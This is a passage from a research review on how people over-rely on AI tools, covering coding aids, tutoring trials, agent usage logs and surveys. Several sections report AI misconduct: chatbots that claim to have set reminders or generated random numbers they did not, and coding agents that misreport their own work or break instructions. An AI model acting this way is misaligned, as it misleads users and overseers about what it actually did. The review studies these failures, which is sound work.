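Programmers worked significantly faster with highlights on tokens likely to be edited than with highlights on low-probability tokens, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit, and one participant ignored those highlights as noise.

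Programmers changed 65% of the tokens that the likely-edit method highlighted, compared with 46% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For improbable tokens, the figures were 26% with highlighting and 23% without, so the programmers were not simply editing whatever the tool marked.

The experiment shows what good highlights could do, but not how a tool could produce them. The researchers found the likely edits by asking nine other programmers to correct the same three pieces of code, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. A real tool has to predict the edits in code that nobody has corrected yet. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem, using a collection of incorrect AI-written code paired with the smallest repairs that fix it.

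Good highlights could also lead people to neglect the rest of the code. Deleting the unwanted zero was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw the zero highlighted submitted this flawed version, about the same share as in the other groups. They took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for people without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance on the highlights, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

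### Showing the choices the model made

Participants in that experiment also complained that the highlights didn't show what was wrong. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built *HiLDe*, a coding assistant that shows alternatives along with its highlights. For example, if the assistant writes code that scrambles passwords before storing them, but uses a fast method that attackers can break, HiLDe highlights the method's name. Clicking on the name opens a list of other methods the model considered, with a note on how each differs. If the programmer picks a safer one, the model rewrites the code that follows.

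HiLDe also starts from the model's probabilities. In early trials, highlighting based on these probabilities marked far too many trivial choices and missed popular functions that are unsafe for a particular purpose. The researchers therefore had a second model rate how much each alternative would change the program's behaviour, and HiLDe highlights only the choices where the change is significant.

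Eighteen people, mostly students, completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code. The tasks made security mistakes likely, but nobody told participants to focus on security.

Participants wrote code with 31% fewer vulnerabilities when using HiLDe than with the ordinary assistant, averaging 2.67 instead of 3.89 (*p* = 0.01). They deliberately repaired about 30 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 12 without it. They also spent an average of 76 seconds before accepting a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 without it.

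Ordinary testing would not have revealed this difference. The code passed the supplied tests in 70 of 72 cases, but everyone who used the ordinary assistant for the password task stored the passwords unsafely. HiLDe is the clearest example here of a display that reduced over-reliance, because participants accepted fewer bad suggestions. The study doesn't show whether they also rejected more good ones.

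HiLDe seems to have taught people something about both security and AI. Five participants who used the ordinary assistant saw the same pattern in several suggestions and assumed it was the standard or correct way. With HiLDe, one participant wondered why the safest option wasn't the model's first choice, and reasoned that the model had learned from what most people write. This was an accurate insight into how such models fail, but the researchers didn't test whether people could apply it later without HiLDe.

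The effect on trust is unclear. Anaya González and colleagues write that participants trusted AI-generated code more after using HiLDe, but the average they report is lower with HiLDe (3.39) than with the ordinary assistant (3.72). Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with both tools, although their solutions with HiLDe were safer.

A tool like this can only offer alternatives that the model produces. One task, about restricting access to files, had a security hole that no one using HiLDe fully closed. One participant using the ordinary assistant did fully close it, after reading outside documentation.

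Highlights and alternatives also help only if the programmer reads the code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews a style of programming in which people describe what they want and judge the result by running it, so they may never see a highlighted line.

### Giving hints instead of answers

A tutor can withhold the solution so that students have to work it out. The best-known test of this is a school trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025).

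In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey had four 90-minute maths sessions, covering around 15% of the term's material, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

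| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, compared with no AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score, compared with no AI | 17% lower | about the same |

A student who would have scored 60 on the exam after practising without AI would have scored about 50 after practising with GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used it as a crutch. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its users scored much higher in practice without doing better on the exam. Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have seemed to teach students a great deal.

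Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included contributions from teachers. The trial therefore can't show how much of the protection came from the hints alone. The teachers' contributions may have made the tutor's help more accurate as well as less revealing.

The trial measured learning and provides little evidence about reliance. GPT Tutor may have protected students' maths skills without making them any better at noticing a chatbot's errors. A designer interested in reliance could add a second exam, in which students mark a chatbot's solutions as right or wrong.

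### Hints with and without a place to practise

Withholding answers may not be enough. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a team at Tsinghua University compared three ways of learning competitive programming, all using the same underlying model. One group used a plain chatbot that could write complete solutions. A second used a chatbot that the researchers had told to act as a teacher and not give complete solutions. The third used AI Cosmos, which also withheld solutions but added a workspace where students could write, run and debug code while they talked to the AI.

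Students had two training sessions. In each, they solved one problem with the AI, a second with its help if they needed it, and a third alone. A week later, they took a test with two new problems. Two experts judged whether each solution substantially implemented the right method, without knowing which system the student had used.

| | Plain chatbot | Teacher instructions | AI Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
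| Students | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Average test score (0–100) | 61.5 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Problems mastered, out of 2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Students who mastered both | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The groups' test scores did not differ significantly, but the estimated differences are very uncertain. Compared with the plain chatbot, the teacher instructions could have lowered scores by as much as 32 points or raised them by as much as 9 (95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages). AI Cosmos users mastered significantly more problems than students whose chatbot had only the teacher instructions (*p* = 0.024).

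The score differs from the mastery rating because a program can earn points by passing some tests without using the method students were meant to learn. Students who had used AI Cosmos earned some credit about as often as those who had used the plain chatbot (82% and 85% of solutions). But the experts judged that 55% of the AI Cosmos group's solutions showed mastery, compared with 38% of the chatbot group's. The chatbot group's lower mastery resembles the loss of understanding among users of coding agents, whose programs still worked.

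The researchers recruited 140 students but analysed only the 54 who completed everything. Some of the others already knew the material. Students also had to solve every training problem in full to move on, so weaker ones may have dropped out more often in some groups than in others, although the groups had similar scores before the training. When the researchers divided the groups further by level, the smallest subgroups had only seven people, far too few to show who benefits most.

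In a larger trial by the same team, 111 students prepared for law exams. Their scores rose by 15.7 points with the plain chatbot, 18.5 with the teacher instructions and 22.8 with AI Cosmos. Only the difference between AI Cosmos and the plain chatbot was significant. Among the 54 students who took another test about four weeks later, the groups no longer differed significantly. Neither trial had a group without AI, so the trials can't show whether any of the three systems taught students more than a textbook would have.

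Telling a chatbot to behave like a teacher made no reliable difference in either trial. A more promising explanation for AI Cosmos's results is its structured practice, which lets students make errors and fix them. This would fit the earlier finding that chatbot users learn less about debugging because they run into fewer errors.

### Tutors that stay within a course

Another way to restrict a tutor is to limit it to course materials. Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026), in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, describe such a system for business students learning Python. When a student asks a question, the system searches the course's slides, examples and assignments for relevant passages and sends them to an OpenAI model, with instructions to give hints and guiding questions. Students can choose whether the tutor also sees their code and the task.

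The 39 students who completed a survey liked the tool. They gave it 4.18 out of 5 for avoiding complete solutions, but only 3.36 for helping them develop their own solution from its hints. They rated their trust in its answers at 4.03. Groher and colleagues did not test learning and leave that for future work.

Students also sent the tutor questions that its designers had hoped to discourage. In 61 of 304 questions, students asked for an explanation of a concept, but in 47 they asked the tutor to write the solution, and in another 31 they just pasted code. Groher and colleagues conclude that students mainly used it to learn. The logs support this only in part, because they record students' questions but not how students used the hints.

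The pilot trial in *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* did check whether students remembered what they had studied with a chatbot built around their curriculum. The students prepared one case with the chatbot and another with traditional resources. With the chatbot, they wrote better preparatory work (10.3 points out of 12, compared with 9.4) and did better in group discussions. On a later test, they scored 1.7 out of 2 with the chatbot and 1.5 with traditional resources, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). A two-point test is too coarse to reveal much about what they retained.

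### Modes that explain or hand work back

Companies have built similar ideas into their products. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions. Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, an explanatory style and a learning style. Both add notes about the code as the agent works, and the learning style also leaves small pieces of code for the user to write.

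Controlled tests of these commercial modes are scarce. A study mode is largely a set of instructions to the usual model, so a reasonable comparison is the Tsinghua students whose chatbot had teacher instructions. They did not reliably learn more than students with a plain chatbot. The learning style in Claude Code requires users to write some of the code themselves, whereas an explanatory style only gives them more to read. In the Trio experiment, people who asked for explanations along with their code did fairly well on the quiz, but they chose to ask, so the explanations may not be the reason they did well.

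Users' approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it works. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers debugged Python code with either the standard error messages or versions rewritten by a language model. They rated the rewritten messages as more readable and less demanding, especially the short, practical ones, but these ratings clearly did not match the objective results.

A mode that users can switch off also helps only those who leave it on. *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a course in which Kapoor and others gave 885 students a tutor with an optional "See Solution" button. Half the students used the button on at least one of three problems, and 14% used it on all three.

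### What students do between questions

Barron and colleagues recorded how 480 students in two introductory Python courses worked on a short programming task. Students could ask a GPT-4o tutor for help. The researchers had told the tutor to start with questions, then give hints about the relevant concept, and offer partial code only after a student had made a sustained effort.

In 46% of the intervals between questions, students neither edited nor ran their code. Barron and colleagues call this passive behaviour, although some of these students may have been reading the reply and thinking about what to ask next. The task ended successfully after 81% of passive intervals, compared with 84% of intervals in which students briefly edited or tested their code.

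Thirty-one students asked their first question before trying anything. Nearly all of this group's questions were dependent, meaning they left the AI to identify the problem or decide what to do next. For example, a student might paste in code without a question instead of asking why a loop stops too early. Yet 97% of these students completed the task, compared with 67% of those who struggled longest before asking for help. The students who struggled may have been weaker, and the others may have finished mainly because of the tutor. Without a test of what students could do afterwards, completion rates can't show who learned more.

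The researchers then adapted the tutor's instructions to what each student had just been doing. A student who kept asking questions without touching the code would get a different response from one who had been debugging for several minutes. In an afternoon class with this version, 21% of intervals were passive, compared with 50% in a morning class with the ordinary one. The afternoon students also made about twice as many edits between questions. Their completion rate was 44%, compared with 33% in the morning class, but this difference was not significant.

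The researchers did not assign students to the two classes at random, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the change. Students may also edit more without learning more. The adapted tutor looks like a good candidate for a randomised trial with an exam at the end.

### AI comments on students' own code

A tool can also comment on code that students write themselves. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach in a master's course in Melbourne, where teams built software for real clients. When a student proposed a change to the team's code, an OpenAI model could review it against a checklist that included naming, duplicated code and faulty logic. The researchers designed the tool to recommend improvements without supplying finished code.

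Students changed their code again after 24 of 75 AI reviews in 2023 and 33 of 100 in 2024, or about a third each year. Oliveira and colleagues treat this as a sign that students responded to feedback. But they counted any later change, whether or not it addressed the AI's comments, and didn't compare these proposals with ones the AI hadn't reviewed. Students revised their proposals often anyway, averaging about 15 recorded changes per proposal in 2023 and eight in 2024.

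In the paper's main example, it is hard to tell whether the AI's comments led to the students' changes. The comments mostly asked for better documentation. Students made ten changes within the next 40 minutes, but these mostly dealt with forms, login and error handling, and the students may have already planned them.

In a voluntary survey of 16 students, 80% agreed that the tool had improved their coding skills. All 80 participants in 2023 wrote reflections, many of them favourable, but these counted towards their grades. The share of teams using the tool fell from 93% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, when students were more used to having AI in their other tools. Oliveira and colleagues did not test whether students became better at reviewing code themselves, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

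## What records of everyday AI use show

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, and participants knew researchers were studying them. Companies and researchers have logs of ordinary use, which record what people typed, approved and interrupted while doing their own work. These logs can cover hundreds of thousands of people and show behaviour that is hard to study in a laboratory, such as how someone supervises a coding agent after several hundred sessions.

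Chat logs rarely show what the user believed or whether an answer was right. They also leave out checks made outside the chat, such as looking up a fact in a book. And because people choose how they use an AI, a difference between two groups of users may come from differences between the people rather than from how they used the AI.

A user's silence is especially hard to interpret. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model look for failures in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those, the user gave no sign of having noticed. Nearly two thirds of all the conversations contained only one message from the user, so many users never responded to the answer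 they got. In longer conversations, the share of failures that users gave no sign of noticing fell to 50%. Some of the silent users probably believed a wrong answer, while others probably saw that it was useless and left.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it approve all its own actions. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked both choices among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around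 9%.

Anthropic interprets these figures as showing that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. That would be sensible if most steps rarely need checking, but the figures could have other explanations.

Switching to auto-approval may itself lead to more interruptions, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one in advance and has less need to interrupt. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and the share of sessions using auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%. For that change alone to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it. The gap is probably smaller than that, so the setting is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

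Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more often when a task is complex. The two groups contain different people, too. Reaching 750 sessions in the five months between the sign-up date and publication required an average of about five a day. People who disliked the tool would have left long before then, and those who stayed may have supervised it this way from the start.

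Even if experience changes how people supervise the agent, the figures don't show that experienced users supervise it more selectively. Someone who interrupted 9% of turns at random would produce the same rate. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was correcting Claude or supplying missing technical context, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic didn't break these reasons down by how experienced the users were.

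The right number of interruptions also depends on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have supervised Claude just as carefully but found less to correct.

### What developers object to and what they miss

Outside researchers can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but some developers publish their own. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from consenting open-source developers. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

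Users objected about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves, so people who hand over the coding do not simply accept whatever they get. But they seem to miss some serious faults. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code that developers saved to their projects. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent had shared the work and 0.12 when people had written everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, but people can easily miss vulnerabilities if they judge code only by running it.

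Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied the objections themselves. They combined sessions from SWE-chat with other public logs, for a total of 20,574, and used an AI model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. An episode could involve several kinds of problem:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
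|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |

Developers can tell that an agent didn't follow an instruction without reading the code, because they remember what they asked for, but a subtle bug is much harder to notice. The table therefore covers only the errors that developers caught and mentioned, and faulty code may be a larger share of those they missed. Tang and colleagues also couldn't count cases where a developer discarded the agent's work or repaired it by hand without saying so.

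### Knowing the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined whether people who know more about a task get more out of an agent. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them.

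The rating measures knowledge of the task, not of AI or programming. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual case.

The model also classified each session by whether it achieved what the user wanted. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task or the user's explicit confirmation. The rates below are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value and subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

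| | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

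Experts also delegated more. Each of their messages led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Much of this difference reflects the work they were doing. After adjusting for that and for the user's occupation, Anthropic found that each of the four steps from novice to expert went with 9% more actions. This compounds to about 41% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with 140% before adjustment.

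These results fit the idea that people who understand the work can direct an agent and catch its mistakes, regardless of how much they know about the system. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

The main weakness is that the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session goes badly and Claude has to keep correcting the user, the user will look less expert. Asking Claude to run tests may raise a user's expertise rating, and it also produces the evidence needed for verified success. The looser measure, partial success, doesn't require that evidence and still shows a gap of about 14 points, but a bad session could lower the expertise rating there too. The study also can't show whether experts accepted fewer of Claude's errors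 or gave it clearer instructions.

People who have used an AI system for longer also tend to get better results from it. In an Economic Index report on how people learn to use its chatbot, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points more often after adjusting for differences such as the task. Claude again judged which conversations succeeded. The longer-standing users may have learned what the chatbot does well and how to ask for it. But Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

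### Fewer questions about finished work

When a chatbot produces something that looks finished, people direct it more closely but question it less. Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026, for its AI Fluency Index. A model recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In 1,209 of the conversations, the chatbot produced an artifact, such as an app, a document or code.

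| What the user did | Difference in conversations with an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Asked the AI to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |

A polished result may make people less suspicious. If so, users would question the AI least in the cases that experiments with coding agents suggest they understand poorly. But Anthropic points out that facts may matter less for some artifacts, such as the layout of a web page, and that users may test an app or show a draft to a colleague without mentioning it in the chat. Running a program is often a better check than asking the chatbot to justify it. Users who explained their goal in detail may also have left out less context.

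The same analysis found that people who built on the chatbot's earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as people who didn't. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation partly for this reason. The correlation is weak support for that advice, because longer conversations give users more opportunities both to build on replies and to question them.

### How often people question a chatbot's answers

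Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly. They used a language model to identify 368,644 pairs in which the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

In 28.7% of the exchanges that Biswas and Lin labelled, the user either asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. They labelled the rest as accepting, but this means only that the user carried on without visibly objecting. They also had to leave out answers that received no reply, including those that users believed and acted on straight away.

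Chatbots often gave users little to check. A detection method flagged about 32% of the answers as appealing to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% of answers contained a web address. About two thirds of the flagged answers really made such an appeal, and some links may have been lost when people exported their chats. After correcting for the false detections, answers that appealed to authority still outnumbered answers with a web address by about 16 to 1.

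The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of how the user would respond. A statistical model given only features of the wording predicted the user's reaction barely better than chance, scoring 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. The ratio of checks to acceptances was only 10% higher for answers with expressions of uncertainty, which a designer might add to encourage checking.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Someone who had questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, mostly because some conversations contained a lot of questioning throughout. Within the same conversation, estimates ranged from 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely, depending on the method. Questioning one answer therefore doesn't seem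 to make people much more watchful afterwards.

Nobody scored the answers for accuracy, so a rate of 28.7% could be too high or too low.

### Behaviour that goes with accepting errors

To find out which behaviours accompany over-reliance, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, so *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports a controlled experiment instead of an analysis of everyday logs. Its 77 participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task, and a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

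The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which used GPT-4, to make particular errors. For the article and the trip, they measured over-reliance as the share of these errors that remained in a participant's final answer. For the survival items, they compared each participant's rankings with and without the chatbot. A program then grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low over-reliance.

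In the trip task, participants who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. Those who kept fewer errors copied and pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. Participants with low over-reliance also tended to read the task carefully before starting. When ranking survival items, they read the chatbot's answer and then finished the ranking themselves, while participants with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each item.

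Some participants paused, doubted the chatbot's ranking and asked it follow-up questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful. Biswas and Lin would count many such questions as checking, but this pattern appeared only in groups with high over-reliance, which complicates the results from everyday conversations. One participant wrote that the chatbot had convinced them after they discussed their disagreement with it. Only nine participants showed this pattern, and the researchers had told the chatbot to stand by its errors, so follow-up questions may work better in ordinary use. Even then, a user who asks a chatbot to confirm its own answer has not consulted an independent source.

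These behaviours are not yet reliable warning signs of over-reliance. The researchers chose tasks too long to finish in time without the chatbot, so heavy copying may partly reflect the deadline. They also gave every stretch of activity the participant's score for the whole task, so they couldn't connect a particular paste to a particular error. Of the 154 groups of activity they found, 18 passed their tests for consistency and had clearly high or low over-reliance.

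### Requests for things the chatbot couldn't do

Some mistaken beliefs do show up in chat logs. O'Brien and colleagues searched WildChat for prompts that assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked. They knew from its public code that it could only exchange text and could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

In one study, AI models screened 11,429 conversations involving Python, and researchers read those that the models flagged. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, they had 754, of which 450 contained at least one potential misconception. In 221 of them, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read a web page or other online source. In 84, the user wanted it to run code, and in 62, to produce something other than text, usually an image.

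The chatbot often hid its limits instead of correcting the user:

- One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot couldn't open the link, so it guessed the names of the columns. When the program failed, it told the user to make sure that those columns existed.
- Another asked for a reminder to call someone in two days. The chatbot replied that it had set one.
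- In a chess-like game, a user asked the chatbot to pick moves with a random-number function, and it claimed to have done so. After the user repeatedly asked how this worked, it admitted that the numbers were made up.

The chatbot explicitly said that it couldn't do something in only 31% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 63% when users wanted images or other non-text output and 25% when they expected it to go online. Users were identified by their internet addresses. Of those who expected the chatbot to go online, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for non-text output asked for it in more than one.

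Perhaps people learned from the missing image that the chatbot couldn't draw, while an invented summary of a web page gave them no reason to change their minds. This would fit the experiment with Marvin, where players learned its error boundary by seeing the result of every decision. But people whose requests visibly failed may also have stopped using the chatbot and so not appeared in the log again.

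Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so some of these requests would now be reasonable. Users still have to know which abilities a product has and whether they are switched on. The count of 450 does not measure how common misconceptions are, because the screening may have missed some misconceptions, and some users may only have been testing the chatbot.

O'Brien and colleagues left out several other possible misconceptions because they couldn't identify them reliably. When a user asks whether some code will work, they may believe the chatbot can run it, or may only want its opinion. The prompt is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask the user which they meant.

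## What surveys and interviews show

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people what they believe about AI, including people who avoid it and so leave no chat logs. But these methods usually provide only self-reported data on behavior.

### Who wants to use AI

In the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel generally found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Before these studies, the researchers ran four polls in which 64% to 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 insurance executives whom the researchers surveyed said they would aim new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

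One study compared AI literacy and willingness to use AI across 27 countries. The researchers measured literacy with an index of AI "talent", based on job titles, online programming activity and coursework, and willingness with a poll on four statements, such as that AI products make life easier. Each doubling of the talent score was associated with about 6 percentage points less agreement with these statements, or about 4 after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a country can have many AI specialists while the people who answer its polls know little about AI.

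The other six studies tested people's knowledge directly, with 25 questions that the researchers had developed or 17 that AI models had written.

| Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
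| 1,006 Americans | Preferred AI to a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreed with the four poll statements (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferred AI to a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preferred AI to a person for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the task |

Among the Americans in the third row, someone with ten more correct answers therefore rated their preference for AI about one point lower. Knowledge explains only a small part of the differences between people, about 7% of the variation in the study of past use.

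Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random gets few test questions right and gives ratings near the middle of the scale. If most attentive people prefer a human, that person will seem to know less and to like AI more. About 42% of the undergraduates failed an attention check, but the result held without them. The researchers screened participants in the other studies.

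### When AI seems magical

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical. Writing a poem or a joke seems to require feelings or a sense of humour, so people feel awe when a machine writes one, and the awe makes them want to use the machine. Someone who knows that a model can produce a joke by matching patterns is less impressed.

Participants with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical". They also reported more awe, although they rated AI as less capable and feared its effects more. Their greater willingness to use AI therefore didn't come from a higher opinion of its abilities.

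It is less clear how much of the link the sense of magic explains. Among the 1,006 Americans, it accounted for roughly 10% to 30%. In the next study, the path through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link. But the researchers measured all these attitudes in the same questionnaire, and people may call AI magical because they already like using it.

The differences between tasks are better evidence for the theory. Across the 26 tasks, the link was weaker for tasks that people thought depended on data and calculation than for tasks they thought needed intuition or feelings. In the last study, the researchers compared pairs of tasks from the same field, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet and checking its sources. People with lower scores were again more willing to hand AI tasks like writing the opinion piece, but people with higher scores were more willing to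 hand it tasks like checking sources.

### What willingness leaves out

None of these studies measured whether people accepted wrong outputs. Suppose one person asks a chatbot 100 questions, gets 20 wrong answers and accepts four of them. Another asks 20 questions, gets four wrong answers and accepts three. The first person is more willing to use AI, but the second over-relies on it more, accepting 75% of the wrong answers compared with 20%.

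The assignment study came closest, because its scale ranged from refusing to use the chatbot to submitting its text unchanged, with fact-checking as one of the steps in between. But the students were predicting what they would do with imaginary assignments.

The studies also don't show how teaching people about AI would affect them, because the researchers measured the knowledge people already had. They suggest that teaching could reduce AI's appeal. This would fit the Estonian trial, in which pupils who had read a lesson about ChatGPT rejected more of its right answers.

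### An experiment with the opposite result

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on a chatbot more. The 407 British participants read about an imaginary city planning a flood-barrier system. Experts recommended setting money aside for the system's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the recommended budget, discussed it with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and decided again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, but not to tell participants what to decide.

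Between 54% and 60% of the participants who first approved the budget switched to rejecting it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approving it. Some versions related their explanations to the participant's job or hobbies, and some used praise and emojis, but neither feature detectably changed decisions.

The researchers measured AI literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven AI-related items. People who reported more familiarity were more likely to reject the budget after the chat (path coefficient 0.176, *p* = 0.008). A path coefficient measures the strength of a link while holding the other factors in the model constant, which here included trust, personality and how often people used chatbots. Based on the published estimates, a person with a 57% chance of switching would have about a 66% chance if their familiarity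 were one standard deviation higher. Yet people who reported more familiarity rated the assistant's competence slightly lower.

Yazan and colleagues didn't measure over-reliance, because the budget question had no right answer. Someone who changed their mind may have weighed the arguments sensibly.

### Why the two results may differ

Tully's participants took a test, while Yazan's rated themselves. Yazan and colleagues suggest that their measure may partly reflect confidence, and confident people may be more willing to overrule an expert after hearing some counterarguments. Such self-ratings can still be informative. Yazan and colleagues adapted theirs from a survey about the web, in which familiarity with particular terms predicted people's observed skills better than a general rating of ability did.

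Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) also used self-ratings in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, but could count wrong answers. They gave 50 students 14 Python problems with chatbot advice, which was misleading on six of them. Self-rated AI literacy had no significant link with following bad advice or rejecting good advice. With 50 students, though, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as weak as the one Yazan and colleagues found.

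Students who rated their programming knowledge higher relied on the advice more appropriately (*r* = 0.37). They rejected less of the good advice, but didn't follow significantly less of the bad advice. As in the records of coding sessions, knowing the subject seems to have helped more than knowing about AI.

The two studies also measured different behaviour. Tully's participants said whether they wanted AI to do something, while everyone in Yazan's experiment had to talk to the assistant. A person may avoid chatbots in general and still find a particular argument convincing. But people with lower test scores also reported having used AI more, and the budget decision was hypothetical, so the difference between the studies is not simply between what people say they want and what they do.

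The simplest explanation for the apparent conflict is the type of task. People probably think that judging whether a risk estimate is exaggerated takes data more than feelings, and for such tasks Tully and colleagues also found that people who knew more were more willing to use AI. The two results may therefore agree. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people's knowledge, ask them to rate it themselves, and have them judge right and wrong outputs on both kinds of task.

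### Relying on AI without trusting it

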